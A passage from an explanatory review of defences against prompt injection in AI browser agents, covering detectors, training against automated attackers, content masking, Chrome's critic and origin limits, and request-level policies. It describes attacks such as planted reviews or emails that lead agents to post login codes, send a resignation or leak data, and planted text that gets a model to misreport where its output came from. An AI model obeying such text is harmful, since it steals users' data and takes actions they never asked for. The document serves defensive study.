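Wang and colleagues found no statistically significant loss in the assistant's ability to complete tasks with SOPGuard. They may have missed a loss, because each comparison used only five repetitions, and on some benchmarks BrowserOS failed most tasks with or without SOPGuard. The results on SOPBench's own harmless tasks are more reassuring, since BrowserOS completed all of them both with and without SOPGuard.

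### When the model rewords the data

A filter that searches for a card number or an email address can miss the data once the model has encoded it, as happened in CometJacking. SOPGuard's labels depend on where text came from, not on what it looks like, so in principle they can survive a summary, a translation or an encoding, but only if the model correctly identifies the sources of its own text.

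To test this, the researchers had the assistant read pages from two to ten origins and then derive a series of results, some from earlier results. Human annotators determined the correct labels *O* for each result. The researchers compared these with SOPGuard's labels *O′* by the Jaccard coefficient, the number of labels the two sets share divided by the number of different labels in both:

*|O ∩ O′| / |O ∪ O′|*

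GPT-5.4 and OpenAI o3 averaged at least 0.955 for every number of origins. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini did worse but stayed above 0.9 with up to eight origins. Wang and colleagues warn that SOPGuard may not work well with weaker models.

Errors with the same score can have different consequences, so an average of 0.955 does not mean that 4.5% of thefts would succeed. In Ana's case, if the model left out the shop and labelled the draft with the forum alone, the score would be 0.5 and the address would go out without a warning. If she were posting text from the shop and her bank, and the model left out only the shop, the score would also be 0.5, but the warning would appear because the bank's label would still differ from the forum's.

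An attacker could try to cause the first kind of error by stating in the planted text that the reply came entirely from the forum, since the model reads that text when it identifies its sources. Wang and colleagues tried this in 100 sampled cases. Handwritten attempts hardly raised the violation rate, and automatically improved ones raised it slightly but needed many more tries. The 0.00 rate does not include these attacks, and the researchers acknowledge that stronger ones may exist.

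The attack is difficult for two reasons. First, the planted text must get the model both to disclose the data and to misreport its source. Second, if the assistant copies text that already has an entry in the table, SOPGuard looks up the label without using the model. Rewording the text removes the second protection, so an attacker has some reason to ask for a paraphrase.

### What the labels do not cover

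SOPGuard checks tools that type text into a page. An assistant can also leak data through the web addresses it opens, so a browser would need to compare labels before opening an address too. CometJacking would have been even harder to catch, because it took data from Perplexity's memory and connectors and sent it out using code.

Origin labels also treat everything on one site alike. In another Trail of Bits test, a hostile direct message on Instagram made an assistant collect contact names or parts of other messages when the user asked for a summary. If the assistant could type on the page, it could send this data to the attacker in the Instagram chat. Both the stolen data and the destination have Instagram's origin, so SOPGuard would raise no warning. It also would not warn if an assistant copied code from a private GitHub repository into a public GitHub discussion.

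In other cases the origin is too narrow. Two host names owned by the same company are different origins, and SOPGuard would prompt the user for approval whenever the assistant moved text between them. Someone who works with such services all day could see many prompts for harmless transfers, and Roesner and Kohlbrenner cite research showing that frequent prompts make people less careful.

The design relies on the user's decision. Wang and colleagues count a transfer as authorised once the user approves it, so the 0.00 rate measures whether SOPGuard requested approval, not how often a user would make the right choice.

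The choice is easiest when the user expected no transfer, as when Ana was only confirming a meeting, and harder when she wants to move some data. Suppose she asks the assistant to copy her delivery address from the shop into a courier's form, and the form contains a planted question about the last digits of her card. A pop-up that names only the shop and the courier would look the same whether or not the assistant was also sending the card digits. She could notice the theft if the pop-up also displayed the exact text the assistant was about to enter.

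## Filtering pages and training models to resist

SOPGuard checks what an assistant is about to type, after the model has read the attacker's text. A vendor can also act earlier by cleaning the page before the model sees it or by training the model to ignore planted instructions. Perplexity, OpenAI and Anthropic have published work of this kind.

### What a rule can remove

Some text on a page is meant for software and never appears on the screen. *BrowseSafe* (Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues, 2025) lists five places where an attacker can hide text: HTML comments, data attributes (values attached to an element for scripts to use), text that the page's styling makes invisible, hidden form fields, and attributes that describe an element's meaning. Ordinary program code can delete all of these without judging what the text says. It can also delete invisible characters, such as zero-width spaces,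 which a model may read even though a person can't see them.

Deletion can remove useful content, because legitimate sites use the same features as attackers. Many pages include hidden text for screen readers, and an assistant that reads the accessibility tree may depend on it to learn what an icon does. Persian and several Indian scripts need some zero-width characters for correct spelling. Hidden form fields are easier to withhold from the model, since the browser submits them whether or not the model has read them.

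No such rule works for a plain visible sentence. Iqbal compares the problem with cross-site scripting, which websites guard against by removing from users' posts anything the browser could run as code. A planted instruction in ordinary English contains no code, so it passes through unchanged. A sentence asking the reader to send receipts to a certain address may be an attack or part of a shop's returns policy. Instructions drawn into an image, as in Brave's screenshot attack on Comet, also get past a filter that works on HTML.

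Filtering rules also remove the attacks that detection models catch most easily. Zhang and colleagues tested more than 20 detection models and found them most accurate on instructions in hidden elements, such as comments and data attributes. The models did worst when the attacker had rewritten a visible footer or table cell to include the instruction.

### How Perplexity built BrowseSafe

A detector is a separate model that checks whether a page contains an injection. Perplexity's first published detector, BrowseSafe, examines any web content that the browser's tools retrieve before the assistant's main model receives it. According to The Decoder's *Perplexity's BrowseSafe tries to patch the gaping security holes*, Perplexity built it on Qwen3-30B-A3B, an openly available language model.

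To give the detector realistic examples to learn from, Zhang and colleagues modelled artificial pages on 100,000 anonymised page readings from a browser agent with millions of users. They planted attacks in some of these pages. A language model rewrote existing paragraphs to fit each attack to the page's subject and invented web addresses that resembled the site's own. Of the resulting 14,719 pages, they used 11,039 for training and 3,680 for testing.

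Both the hostile and the clean pages contained distractors, harmless elements that resemble an attack, such as a hidden field with a security token. Without them, a detector could score well by treating every hidden field as hostile. Zhang and colleagues measured the effect by balanced accuracy, which is

*½ · (share of hostile pages caught + share of clean pages passed)*

The models' average score was 90.2% on pages without distractors and 81.2% on pages with three. It was 84.9% for attacks worded as blunt commands and 74.6% for instructions disguised as normal page text. Of the eleven types of attack, the models did worst on those in languages other than English, averaging 76.0%. These averages cover many detectors of very different quality, so they show which attacks are hard to recognise but not how well BrowseSafe itself performed.

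### BrowseSafe++ and the effect of page format

Perplexity had written the BrowseSafe attacks itself, and real attackers might write differently. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a larger benchmark in *BrowseSafe++*, collecting injections from pages that a deployed browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026. They kept each injection's wording and replaced private details in the surrounding page. Of the benchmark's 38,675 attacks, 32,187 came from live websites and the rest from BrowseSafe.

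Each hostile page has a twin that differs only in lacking the injection. Chen and colleagues used these pairs to train BrowseSafe-Guard, a text detector and a screenshot detector with 0.8 billion parameters each. If *f(x⁺)* is the detector's score for the hostile page and *f(x⁻)* its score for the clean twin, training minimises

*½ · [BCE(f(x⁺), 1) + BCE(f(x⁻), 0)] + λ · ln(1 + exp(m − f(x⁺) + f(x⁻)))*

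BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is a standard penalty for a wrong classification. The last term penalises the detector unless the hostile page scores higher than its twin by a margin, *m*, which Chen and colleagues set to 0.5. If the hostile page scores 2.0 and its twin scores 1.8, the logarithm is about 0.85. If the twin scores −1.0 instead, it falls to about 0.08. The detector can't reduce this term by learning that attacks tend to appear on forums, because both pages in a pair are versions of the same forum page.

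The text detector divides a page into overlapping windows of 512 tokens and uses the highest window score, so a short injection counts as much in a long document as in a short one.

Chen and colleagues compared BrowseSafe-Guard with general-purpose models that received only written instructions for detecting injections. The table gives each model's F1 score, followed by the share of clean pages it wrongly flagged. F1 is *2PR / (P + R)*, where precision *P* is the share of flagged pages that are hostile and recall *R* is the share of hostile pages that are flagged.

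| Detector | HTML | Markdown | Accessibility tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98.3, 1.4% | 93.3, 7.4% | 93.0, 5.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.6, 14.3% | 91.3, 15.1% | 91.6, 13.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.3, 21.0% | 89.0, 21.2% | 89.7, 19.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.9, 22.7% | 90.1, 19.2% | 90.7, 17.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.2, 25.3% | 89.5, 21.0% | 87.4, 27.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86.5, 4.0% | 84.9, 3.8% | 84.4, 4.8% |

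The comparison gives BrowseSafe-Guard an advantage because it was trained on 29,500 pairs from the same benchmark. Its lead may be smaller on attacks that Perplexity's collection doesn't include. But size isn't decisive, since a model small enough to cost about 18 cents per 1,000 pages outperformed much larger ones on the task it was trained for.

The three text formats contained the same injections, but BrowseSafe-Guard wrongly flagged over five times as many clean pages in Markdown, a simplified text format, as in HTML. A vendor that tests its detector on HTML but uses Markdown in the product could badly misjudge how well it works. Screenshots were even harder for general models. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the best of the four that Chen and colleagues tested, had an F1 of 78.7 on screenshots, compared with 93.3 for BrowseSafe-Guard's screenshot detector.

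A model can catch more attacks by reading a page in several formats. The open model GPT-OSS 20B caught 73.7% of attacks in its best format and 87.7% when an alarm in any of the three text formats counted. But counting every alarm means accepting the false alarms from all three formats.

The benchmark includes pages in dozens of languages. In 24.4% of the pairs, the injection and the page share no language, usually because an English injection appears on a page in another language. Chen and colleagues do not give detection scores by language, so their results don't show whether the new detector has closed the gap found with the first benchmark.

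### Injections on the live web

In April 2026 Google published a survey of injections on public web pages. Its researchers searched Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for known injection patterns. SecurityWeek reported that they then used Gemini and human reviewers to remove false positives. The search had produced a very large number of these, because much of the matching text came from research papers, security articles and teaching material about prompt injection.

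The genuine injections included pranks, attempts to keep AI agents away, search-engine promotion, helpful guidance and some malicious instructions. A small number were meant to make the model send out data. One was a request for a computer's account file and the contents of its SSH folder, according to Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*. Google did not see a significant number of advanced attacks and concluded that attackers were not yet using the published research at scale.

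The survey probably missed many attacks, because a search for known patterns can't find new wording and Google left social media for a separate study. Brave's attack on Comet was in a Reddit comment, and attacks can also arrive in emails that aren't in any public archive.

Perplexity's collection includes shared documents, forums and email, but it doesn't show how common attacks are either, because Chen and colleagues started with pages that already looked suspicious. A classifier in the browser agent had flagged about 603,000 of them, and simple text patterns had picked out most of the others. After removing duplicates, the researchers had three language models vote on whether each page contained an instruction meant to divert an agent from its task. By their vote, only 58,036 pages, or 5.3%, did. Even if the classifier had flagged all of those pages, at most about 11% of its alarms would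 have been correct by this test.

Chen and colleagues class 96% of the injections in the benchmark as explicit, which fits Google's finding that few attackers use advanced methods. But a detector finds explicit attacks more easily, so a collection that begins with a detector's alarms will contain too many of them. The benchmark is also poor evidence of how often attackers hide their text, because the researchers kept an injection only if it appeared in every format, including the screenshot. They moved some injections elsewhere on the page to meet this condition.

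The number of different combinations of attack type, placement and goal rose from 481 at the end of 2025 to 614 by September 2026, so a detector trained only once would gradually become less effective.

### A 1% false-alarm rate when attacks are rare

Suppose a detector catches 95% of hostile pages and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. These are hypothetical figures, though a good detector might achieve them. If *b* is the share of pages that are hostile, *r* the share of those that the detector catches and *a* its false-alarm rate, the probability that a flagged page is really hostile is

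*r · b / (r · b + a · (1 − b))*

The table applies this to a million page visits, with three assumed values for *b*.

| Hostile pages | Attacks caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

If one page in 10,000 is hostile, a detector that classifies 99% of pages correctly will still be wrong in more than 99% of its alarms. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01%.

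An assistant may also read many pages for one task. Over 50 clean pages, a 1% false-alarm rate gives about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm, if the errors are independent. If the browser blocks each flagged page, many harmless tasks will fail. If it asks the user instead, the user will soon learn that the warnings are usually wrong.

Setting the detector to raise fewer alarms makes it miss more attacks. At a stricter threshold, BrowseSafe-Guard wrongly flagged 0.83% of clean pages in HTML, 0.88% in Markdown and 1.24% in accessibility trees. It still caught about 97% of attacks in HTML but only about 83% in the other two formats, according to a calculation from the F1 scores that Chen and colleagues published for this setting.

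### Attackers who revise their text

A benchmark tests each attack as written, but an attacker can revise a failed one and try again. To measure the effect of these retries, Chen and colleagues gave an automated attacker up to 64 attempts at each of 1,024 tasks. After each failure, one language model analyzed what the target assistant had done and another rewrote the injection. The tests ran in a closed environment with invented private data.

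| Target model | Original injection | After revision | After revision, goals that change something |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 30.7% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65.2% | 28.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6% | 78.8% | 59.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% | 92.9% | 83.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.6% | 95.4% | 91.4% |

All five models would seem nearly immune if judged by the first column alone. The last column is the most relevant to hijacked requests because it covers goals that alter files, messages or other stored data. The other goals only required a false or distorted answer.

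Adding BrowseSafe-Guard helped less than expected from its detection scores. When Chen and colleagues put it in front of another model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, it blocked 94.5% of the original hostile pages. After 64 attempts, however, the attack success rate was still 84.2%, compared with 93.6% without the detector. In nearly all the successful attacks, the attacker had found wording that the detector let through. The detector also blocked 6.9% of clean pages, and the assistant completed 91.2% of harmless tasks, down from 97.9%.

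The filter did slow the attacker down. After eight attempts, attacks had succeeded on 60.4% of tasks with it and 78.9% without it. The delay could help if a vendor notices repeated attempts and responds, but an attacker can test attacks on their own copy of a browser before posting anything.

Another experiment suggests that better recognition alone would not make models safe. Chen and colleagues asked 15 models to classify hostile pages and, separately, to carry out a user's task on the same pages. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model correctly flagged the page when asked to classify it. The researchers counted even a partial step towards the injected instruction, and their prompt told the models to finish every task without asking for confirmation, so these cases are less serious than completed thefts. Even so, a model that can identify an attack may not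 check for one while doing another task.

### OpenAI's automated attacker

OpenAI used an automated attacker to train its model as well as to test it. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes the attacker, a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write injections. In reinforcement learning, a model tries actions and learns from a reward for success. Such a reward suits this problem because a serious attack may take dozens of steps, and its success or failure is clear only at the end.

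Before settling on an attack, the attacking model could send a draft to a simulator, which ran the Atlas agent against it and returned a record of the agent's actions and reasoning. The attacking model then revised the draft and tried again. OpenAI does not show outsiders the agent's full reasoning, so its attacking model had an advantage over outside attackers.

In one attack found through this process, a planted email contained instructions for the agent to send the user's resignation to their chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email while working on it and sent the resignation. The mail service would have received a normal request from the user's own session.

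OpenAI trained a new version of the agent's model on attacks that the old one had failed to resist, and gave it to all Atlas users in December 2025. It also used the attacks to improve the monitoring and safeguards around the model. OpenAI did not publish how often attacks succeeded before and after the training, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

In the later SOPBench tests, Atlas still leaked private data in about two thirds of runs, which limits what one can claim for this work. OpenAI had emphasised long sequences of harmful actions, whereas the SOPBench attacks only added some text to a reply the user had requested. Training against one kind of attack may give little protection against another that looks more like the user's task.

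OpenAI wrote that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It said it aimed to make attacks harder and more expensive. It also advised users to keep the agent logged out where possible and to give it narrow tasks, since a broad request, such as to deal with all new email, makes it easier for planted instructions to influence the agent.

### The NCSC's comparison with SQL injection

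The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gave a structural reason for the same view in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025. SQL is the language programs use to send commands to databases. In an SQL injection, an attacker types part of a command into a field such as a name box, and a poorly written program inserts it into its own command. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's values separately, so the database treats anything typed in the name box as a name.

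The NCSC argues that language models have no equivalent of the parameterised query because they take in instructions and data together. Developers who expect a similar fix may therefore give an assistant more access than is safe. The NCSC recommends that developers assume some injections will succeed and design the surrounding system accordingly.

This argument is about what happens inside the model. It doesn't rule out guarantees from the surrounding software, which can limit what the model reads or does.

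### Anthropic's rates for its Chrome extension

Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* (August 2025) reports tests of the company's own extension on 123 cases based on 29 attack scenarios. When Claude worked without asking the user to approve each step, attacks succeeded in 23.6% of cases without the extension's new safeguards and in 11.2% with them. On a smaller set of attacks specific to browsers, such as instructions in hidden form fields, the safeguards reduced the rate from 35.7% to zero.

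In November 2025, Anthropic reported an attack success rate of about 1% for Claude Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards, against an attacker that could adapt and had 100 attempts at each scenario. Anthropic said that even this rate was a meaningful risk. The tests had changed since August, so the fall from 11.2% to about 1% does not measure the improvement exactly, but the later result is impressive because the attacker was stronger.

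Perplexity tested newer Anthropic models but not the extension. Claude Sonnet 5 resisted revised attacks better than the other six models Chen and colleagues tried, but attacks still succeeded on 30.7% of tasks. That rate is not directly comparable with Anthropic's 1%, because Perplexity used its own attacker, counted distorted answers as successes, and ran its agent without the extension's classifier or approval prompts.

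### Masking untrusted text

A detector tries to find hostile text among harmless text. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes hiding everything an outsider could have written, hostile or not. This avoids the base-rate problem, because the software never has to decide whether a particular review is an attack.

The site's owner labels the parts of each page that hold outside content, such as comments, reviews and advertisements. Before the page reaches the assistant's model, the software replaces each of those parts with a placeholder that gives a name and a number. The menus, buttons and layout remain. Nikolić and colleagues needed only 15 to 30 labelling rules each for GitLab, Booking.com and Reddit.

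If a task depends on hidden text, the assistant's model can send a question about one placeholder to a second, quarantined model, which reads the text but has no browser tools. Its answer must be true or false, a number, a date or one choice from a list the first model supplied. An attacker who completely controls the quarantined model can make it give a wrong answer, but can't pass on a sentence telling the assistant to open another site.

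A choice from a list of ten options carries at most log₂ 10 (about 3.3) bits of information. The software also limits the assistant to five questions about each placeholder, which stops it from reconstructing a text letter by letter.

Nikolić and colleagues claim a guarantee for control flow, meaning hidden text cannot give the assistant new instructions. This assumes the site's owner is honest and every label is correct. To test the guarantee, the researchers planted strengthened attacks in GitLab issues, with goals such as deleting a project or adding an attacker's access key. Against Claude Sonnet 4, the attacks succeeded 17% of the time with no defence, 8% with a written warning in the prompt and 0% with masking. The experiment had only 12 attack goals, so the masking result is persuasive mainly because the defence's design explains why the attacks failed.

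#### What masking costs

In tests of 100 tasks across ten purpose-built websites, three models completed about as many tasks with masking as without it. Masking typically multiplied the cost by 1.05 to 1.84, with larger increases on tasks that needed hidden text. About 15% of the tasks became cheaper, probably because the model had less clutter to read.

The loss of usefulness was clearer on GitLab, where the researchers used 41 kinds of task. The models marked four of them as unsolvable, including one that required the names of a project's main contributors. The quarantined model could not return names because they are free text. When Nikolić and colleagues let it return text if the user approved the answer first, the assistant recovered its full performance. In those cases, the protection depends on the user noticing an instruction in the text.

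Summaries of other people's comments have the same problem. Masking would have kept the Reddit comment from manipulating Comet, but it could not have summarised the discussion without free text. A browser could show the quarantined model's summary to the user and keep it away from the model that controls the tools. Hossen's setup checklist is harder to handle because the user wanted the assistant to act on instructions written in the page.

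#### Labels and wrong answers

Few websites have such labels. Nikolić and colleagues therefore tested whether a language model could infer them from a page's structure. They first removed all the text from the page, so planted instructions could not influence the labelling. The model missed none of the groups of untrusted elements on Reddit, 5.8% of them on Booking.com and 8.5% on GitLab. It also masked some trusted content.

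A single missing label can let attacks through. When the researchers left only the GitLab issue description unmasked, the attack success rate rose from zero to 6%, close to the 8% with a written warning. Iqbal objects that even a careful owner can't label everything, because scripts from advertisers and other companies add content while the page runs. Iqbal's own system, INTACT, needs no labels from the owner.

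Masking also leaves the attacker some influence, because the quarantined model can be misled into giving wrong answers. Suppose the user asks the assistant to invite a colleague to a project called "dotfiles". The project names are masked, so the assistant asks the quarantined model about each one. An attacker who has planted a project with a misleading name may get a "yes" for it. The assistant then invites the colleague to the wrong project, and GitLab receives a valid invitation from the user's account. Nikolić and colleagues suggest checking all the candidates, treating more than one "yes" as a sign of tampering, and asking the user to confirm sensitive actions.

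Masking page elements depends on the site's owner being honest, so it does not cover LayerX's web-page game, where the attacker wrote the whole page. It would not have stopped HashJack either, because the instructions were in the link, not the page. For unfamiliar sites, Nikolić and colleagues would fall back on what masking was meant to replace: detectors and models trained to resist injection.

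## Limiting what the assistant may do: Chrome's design

Detectors and training lower the chance that an assistant obeys planted text, but an attacker who keeps revising the text can still succeed. Privilege separation limits the damage when that happens. It divides a program into parts and gives each part only the powers it needs, so the part that handles hostile input can do little harm by itself.

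Google took this approach with Gemini in Chrome, whose auto browse feature clicks, types and moves between sites in the user's own browser. Parker (2025), a member of Chrome's security team, described the design in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* on 8 December, before the feature came out. A model called the planner reads pages and proposes each action. Parker calls it "inherently vulnerable" to indirect prompt injection. Google trains the planner on known attacks, and a classifier checks every page for injections while the planner works. The other layers must protect the user when both of these defenses fail.

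### A critic that doesn't read the page

Brave had proposed checking every action against the user's request but did not specify what should do the checking. A second model that read the same page might be manipulated by the same text. To avoid this, Google uses a separate Gemini model, the User Alignment Critic, to compare the proposed action with the user's goal. The critic receives metadata about the action but not the raw page, and it can only approve or reject. After a rejection, the planner gets feedback and tries another plan, but it can hand control back to the user if rejections continue.

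According to Parker, an attacker therefore can't poison the critic "directly from the web". An indirect route may remain, because the planner reads the page before it proposes an action. Parker doesn't list what the metadata includes. If it includes the text that the planner would type, some of the attacker's words might reach the critic. Without that text, the critic can't detect that the planner is about to type a login code into a public comment.

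The critic also has to judge clicks on a page it can't read. A button labelled "Continue" might open the next page or place an order, and a hostile page can give its buttons any label.

### Which sites the assistant can reach

Trail of Bits' rule would stop the assistant from sending any request once content from two origins had entered the conversation. Chrome's rule is looser. For each task, a gating function decides which origins are relevant and sorts them into read-only origins, whose pages the assistant can read, and read-writable origins, where it can also click and type. For example, the assistant might collect ingredients from recipe sites and fill a basket at a supermarket. The gating function, like the critic, doesn't receive untrusted page content.

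If a frame's origin is not on the list, Chrome leaves the frame out of what the planner receives, so an unrelated advertisement in that frame can't influence the planner.

The read-only set matters because it reduces the ways data can move between sites. If the assistant can read *r* origins and write to *w* of them, the number of possible routes from one site to another is

*w · (r − 1)*

Three read-only recipe sites and one writable supermarket create three routes, all leading to the supermarket, while four writable sites create twelve. Google's first version tracked only the read-writable set. Parker explained that it was hard to find the right balance before seeing how the restrictions affected real tasks.

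Before the planner opens a new origin, a variant of the critic checks whether the site is relevant. The same check applies when a page redirects the tab to a new origin. Chrome also requires any address the model writes to be known and public. Ordinary program code enforces this rule, so it doesn't depend on a model's judgement. The rule should stop thefts like the one in the HashJack test, where Comet put a customer's account details into the address of a page on the attacker's server.

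### Steps that need the user

Chrome has a fixed list of sensitive sites, such as those for banking or medical information, and asks the user for permission before the assistant opens one. It also asks before the assistant signs in to a site with Google Password Manager, and the planner has no direct access to the stored passwords. The sign-in confirmation gives no protection on sites where the user is already logged in, because the assistant doesn't need to sign in.

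The assistant "will try to pause" before making a purchase or payment or sending a message, then ask permission or have the user complete the step. The word "try" is appropriate because Chrome can't recognise every consequential action on every website from a simple list. A work log shows each step as it happens, and the user can stop the task or take over.

### A planted review at a shop

Suppose a user asks the assistant to add a blue rain jacket under £80 to the basket at a shop where the user has an account. An attacker has planted a review on the product page with instructions for assistants to open the user's mailbox, find the latest login code and post it as a public question about the jacket.

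The classifier may recognise the attack in the review and stop the assistant there. If it doesn't, and the planner follows the review's instructions, the planner proposes opening the mailbox. The user's request doesn't mention email, so the relevance check should block this. The check relies on a model that can make mistakes, but that model doesn't see the review, so the attacker's wording can't influence it directly. The attack would most likely end here, before the mail service received any request.

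The outcome is less certain if the user also asked the assistant to apply a discount code that the shop had sent by email. This makes the mailbox relevant to the task, so Chrome lets the assistant open it. An origin covers the whole mailbox, so the assistant can read the login code as easily as the discount code. The mail service receives an ordinary request for the inbox.

In the shop example, the planner proposes typing a code into a box, which is close to what the user wanted. The critic could detect the difference only if it had information about which code and which box were involved. If the critic approves, Chrome should still ask the user for confirmation before the assistant posts the question, since this is much like sending a message. The theft then succeeds only if Chrome fails to classify the post as sensitive or the user approves it without noticing the code. In either case,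 the shop receives a well-formed request from its own page with the user's login.

Harm within the shop is harder to prevent because the task requires access to the shop. A review could contain instructions to change the saved delivery address or choose a more expensive jacket from another seller. The critic has a fair chance of rejecting the address change. It might approve the wrong jacket if the metadata omits the product or its price, in which case the user would have to notice the error before paying.

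### Changes and outside tests

On 16 January 2026 Google had not yet released the agentic functions even to preview users, according to Bawa (2026), in *Q4 2025 Summary from Chrome Security*. By April auto browse was in use. Google was tuning the layers on real-world usage and had built more sets of test attacks, as Bawa (2026), in *Q1 2026 Summary from Chrome Security*, reported. By October paying subscribers in India could use the feature on desktop and Android, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *Gemini Can Now Browse For You, But Should You Let It?*

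In August, Google described the critic and the limits on origins again for business customers in *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026). Berschadski added that Chrome's history labels background pages that the assistant visited. After an incident, a company could use these labels to separate the assistant's visits from the employee's, which might not be possible with the websites' own logs. Berschadski also claimed that the critic vetoes a hijacked action "instantly", but gave no test results.

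Parker gave none either, although Google has the data to produce them. Google uses automated tests to create malicious sites designed to derail the assistant, and engineers use the attack success rate to judge each change to the defences. Google also pays outside researchers up to $20,000 for demonstrating a serious breach of the assistant's security boundaries.

The outside tests so far cover only parts of the design. Roesner and Kohlbrenner found in early 2026 that Chrome with Gemini met the preconditions for the theft they carried out on Atlas, but they did not demonstrate the full theft on Chrome. The assistant did read a framed page from another origin, but Chrome's filter for frames may still have worked as intended. The page contained part of the answer to the researchers' question, so the gating function could reasonably have classified it as relevant.

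Iqbal found a gap in Chrome's filter that better relevance judgements would not close. Chrome can hide an advertiser's frame, but an advertiser's script can also write directly into the shop's page. The browser then treats the new content as the shop's, and the filter lets it through. In September 2026 Iqbal loaded 1,270 home pages and recorded which script had created or changed each element. Outside parties accounted for 22.7% of a page's elements on average, but the browser's standard attribution assigned only 10% to them. On 86% of the pages, it missed at least one such element. Iqbal did not attack Chrome's assistant, so the figures show how much outside content could pass the filter, not how often an attack would succeed.

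### ceLLMate and the meaning of a request

Chrome's origin sets can't let the assistant fill a basket while preventing it from changing the delivery address, because both happen on the same site. *ceLLMate* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that can make this distinction by checking the web requests that leave the browser, regardless of which clicks produced them.

They based the rules on requests because rules about clicks are easy to get around. In one experiment, they stopped an agent built on Browser Use from opening Hacker News directly, but it searched for the site on DuckDuckGo and clicked the result. The effect of a click at a given point on the screen also depends on the page, while a POST request to GitLab's address for adding an access key means the same thing whatever the button looked like.

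ceLLMate requires each website to publish an agent sitemap, which lists the site's important requests and what they mean. In the paper's Amazon example, a GET request for the basket page is "ViewCart" and a POST request to the checkout is "PlaceOrder". The site or another trusted party also writes policies that allow or deny these actions, sometimes with a condition.

Before the assistant starts, a language model selects the smallest set of policies that the user's task requires. It reads only the user's request and the policy descriptions, so web pages can't influence the choice. The user sees the selected policies in a dialog and can change them. After that the permissions stay fixed. If *s(r)* is the meaning of request *r* and *A* is the set of allowed actions, the browser sends a listed request only if

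*s(r) ∈ A*

and any conditions hold. For a user who wants to spend at most $50, an order also has to satisfy

*total ≤ 50 and earlier orders = 0*

Without the limit on earlier orders, a hijacked assistant could place two orders of $49 each. The total sometimes appears on the page but not in the request, so ceLLMate also has to wait for the total to update and read it from the page.

This resembles the list of authorised actions that Hossen gave to a test server, except that ceLLMate derives the list from the user's request and enforces it in the browser. In the rain jacket example, the policies would allow requests to view products and change the basket. The browser would block a request to change the address, even if the planted review had caused the model to make it.

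#### Tests and limits of ceLLMate

Meng and colleagues tested how well models select policies for 209 shopping, travel and software-development tasks. GPT-5.1 chose exactly the right set for 201 tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro for 204 and Claude Opus 4.5 for 207. A missing policy makes the task fail, while an extra one lets an attacker do more. On the 32 shopping tasks that also required the model to fill in values such as a spending limit, the models got both the policies and the values right for 26 to 31.

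To test security, the researchers skipped the model and wrote 12 scripts that attacked GitLab directly, such as by deleting a project or adding an attacker's access key. The user's task was only to comment on an issue or upvote it. CeLLMate blocked all 12 attacks. The test was strict in one respect, because it assumed that the attacker already controlled the assistant completely. But every attack needed an action that the policies prohibited, so the result confirms that the blocking works and does not estimate how many real attacks it would stop.

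CeLLMate doesn't examine how the assistant uses a permitted action. If the task allows comments on GitLab issues, a hijacked assistant can put private data in a comment. Wang and colleagues designed SOPGuard to catch such transfers when the data comes from another site, so the two systems would complement each other.

The delay was small. A series of 11 page loads took 13.93 seconds without ceLLMate, 14.94 seconds with a sitemap of 100 entries, and 16.02 seconds with 300. The larger obstacle is that websites would have to write the sitemaps and keep them current. The researchers wrote one by hand for 51 GitLab operations. If a site leaves out an important request, the user is no better protected against it than in an ordinary AI browser. The system also doesn't cover WebSockets, a separate channel that many sites use for live updates.

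Iqbal's objection to labels written by a site's owner applies less to ceLLMate, because a shop's developers know which requests their server accepts. It is unclear whether enough developers would publish a list of those requests.

### INTACT and what an element can do

Iqbal's INTACT requires nothing from websites and evaluates an action by the page element involved. In HTML, a link can open a page and a form can send its fields, but a paragraph can do neither. In a conventional AI browser, a paragraph can still cause a request by leading the model to press a button elsewhere on the page.

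INTACT prevents this by showing the model one element's markup at a time, along with the user's request and a log of earlier steps that contains no text from other elements. The model answers whether the task needs the element and, if so, whether to click it, type into it or select an option. Ordinary program code ties the answer to that element and rejects any action the element can't perform. If the model reads a planted paragraph and answers "click", the click applies to the paragraph and the code discards it. INTACT asks the user before taking any action on an element that an outside party created or changed.

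One of Iqbal's examples is a checkout page that displays an outside payment company's card form in a frame. The company adds a hidden field asking for the names of the items in the basket. A conventional planner filled in the names along with the card details. INTACT could not, because the basket's text was never used in the decision about that field.

#### Tests and costs of INTACT

In the tests on 1,091 real pages, Iqbal told the model to obey planted instructions, so the results don't depend on the model's ability to resist them. Of the attacks, 12.8% got past INTACT's planner, and most of these asked the model to copy page data into a form field the attacker had supplied. Attacks of this kind led to a proposed step on one of the attacker's own elements in 132 of 546 cases. In 101 of those, the planner only proposed clicking the attacker's "Continue" button, and it never copied the requested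 data. The conventional planner copied it in 345 of the 546. When a planted note asked for an action on another element, only 8 of 545 attacks led to a proposed step, each a useless click on the note itself.

This protection makes planning much slower. INTACT made 55 model calls for a typical task and took 83.2 seconds, compared with one call and 2.5 seconds for the conventional planner. Iqbal estimates that running the calls in parallel would cut the time to about 12.5 seconds, but has not built that version. The cost per task roughly doubled, to less than half a cent.

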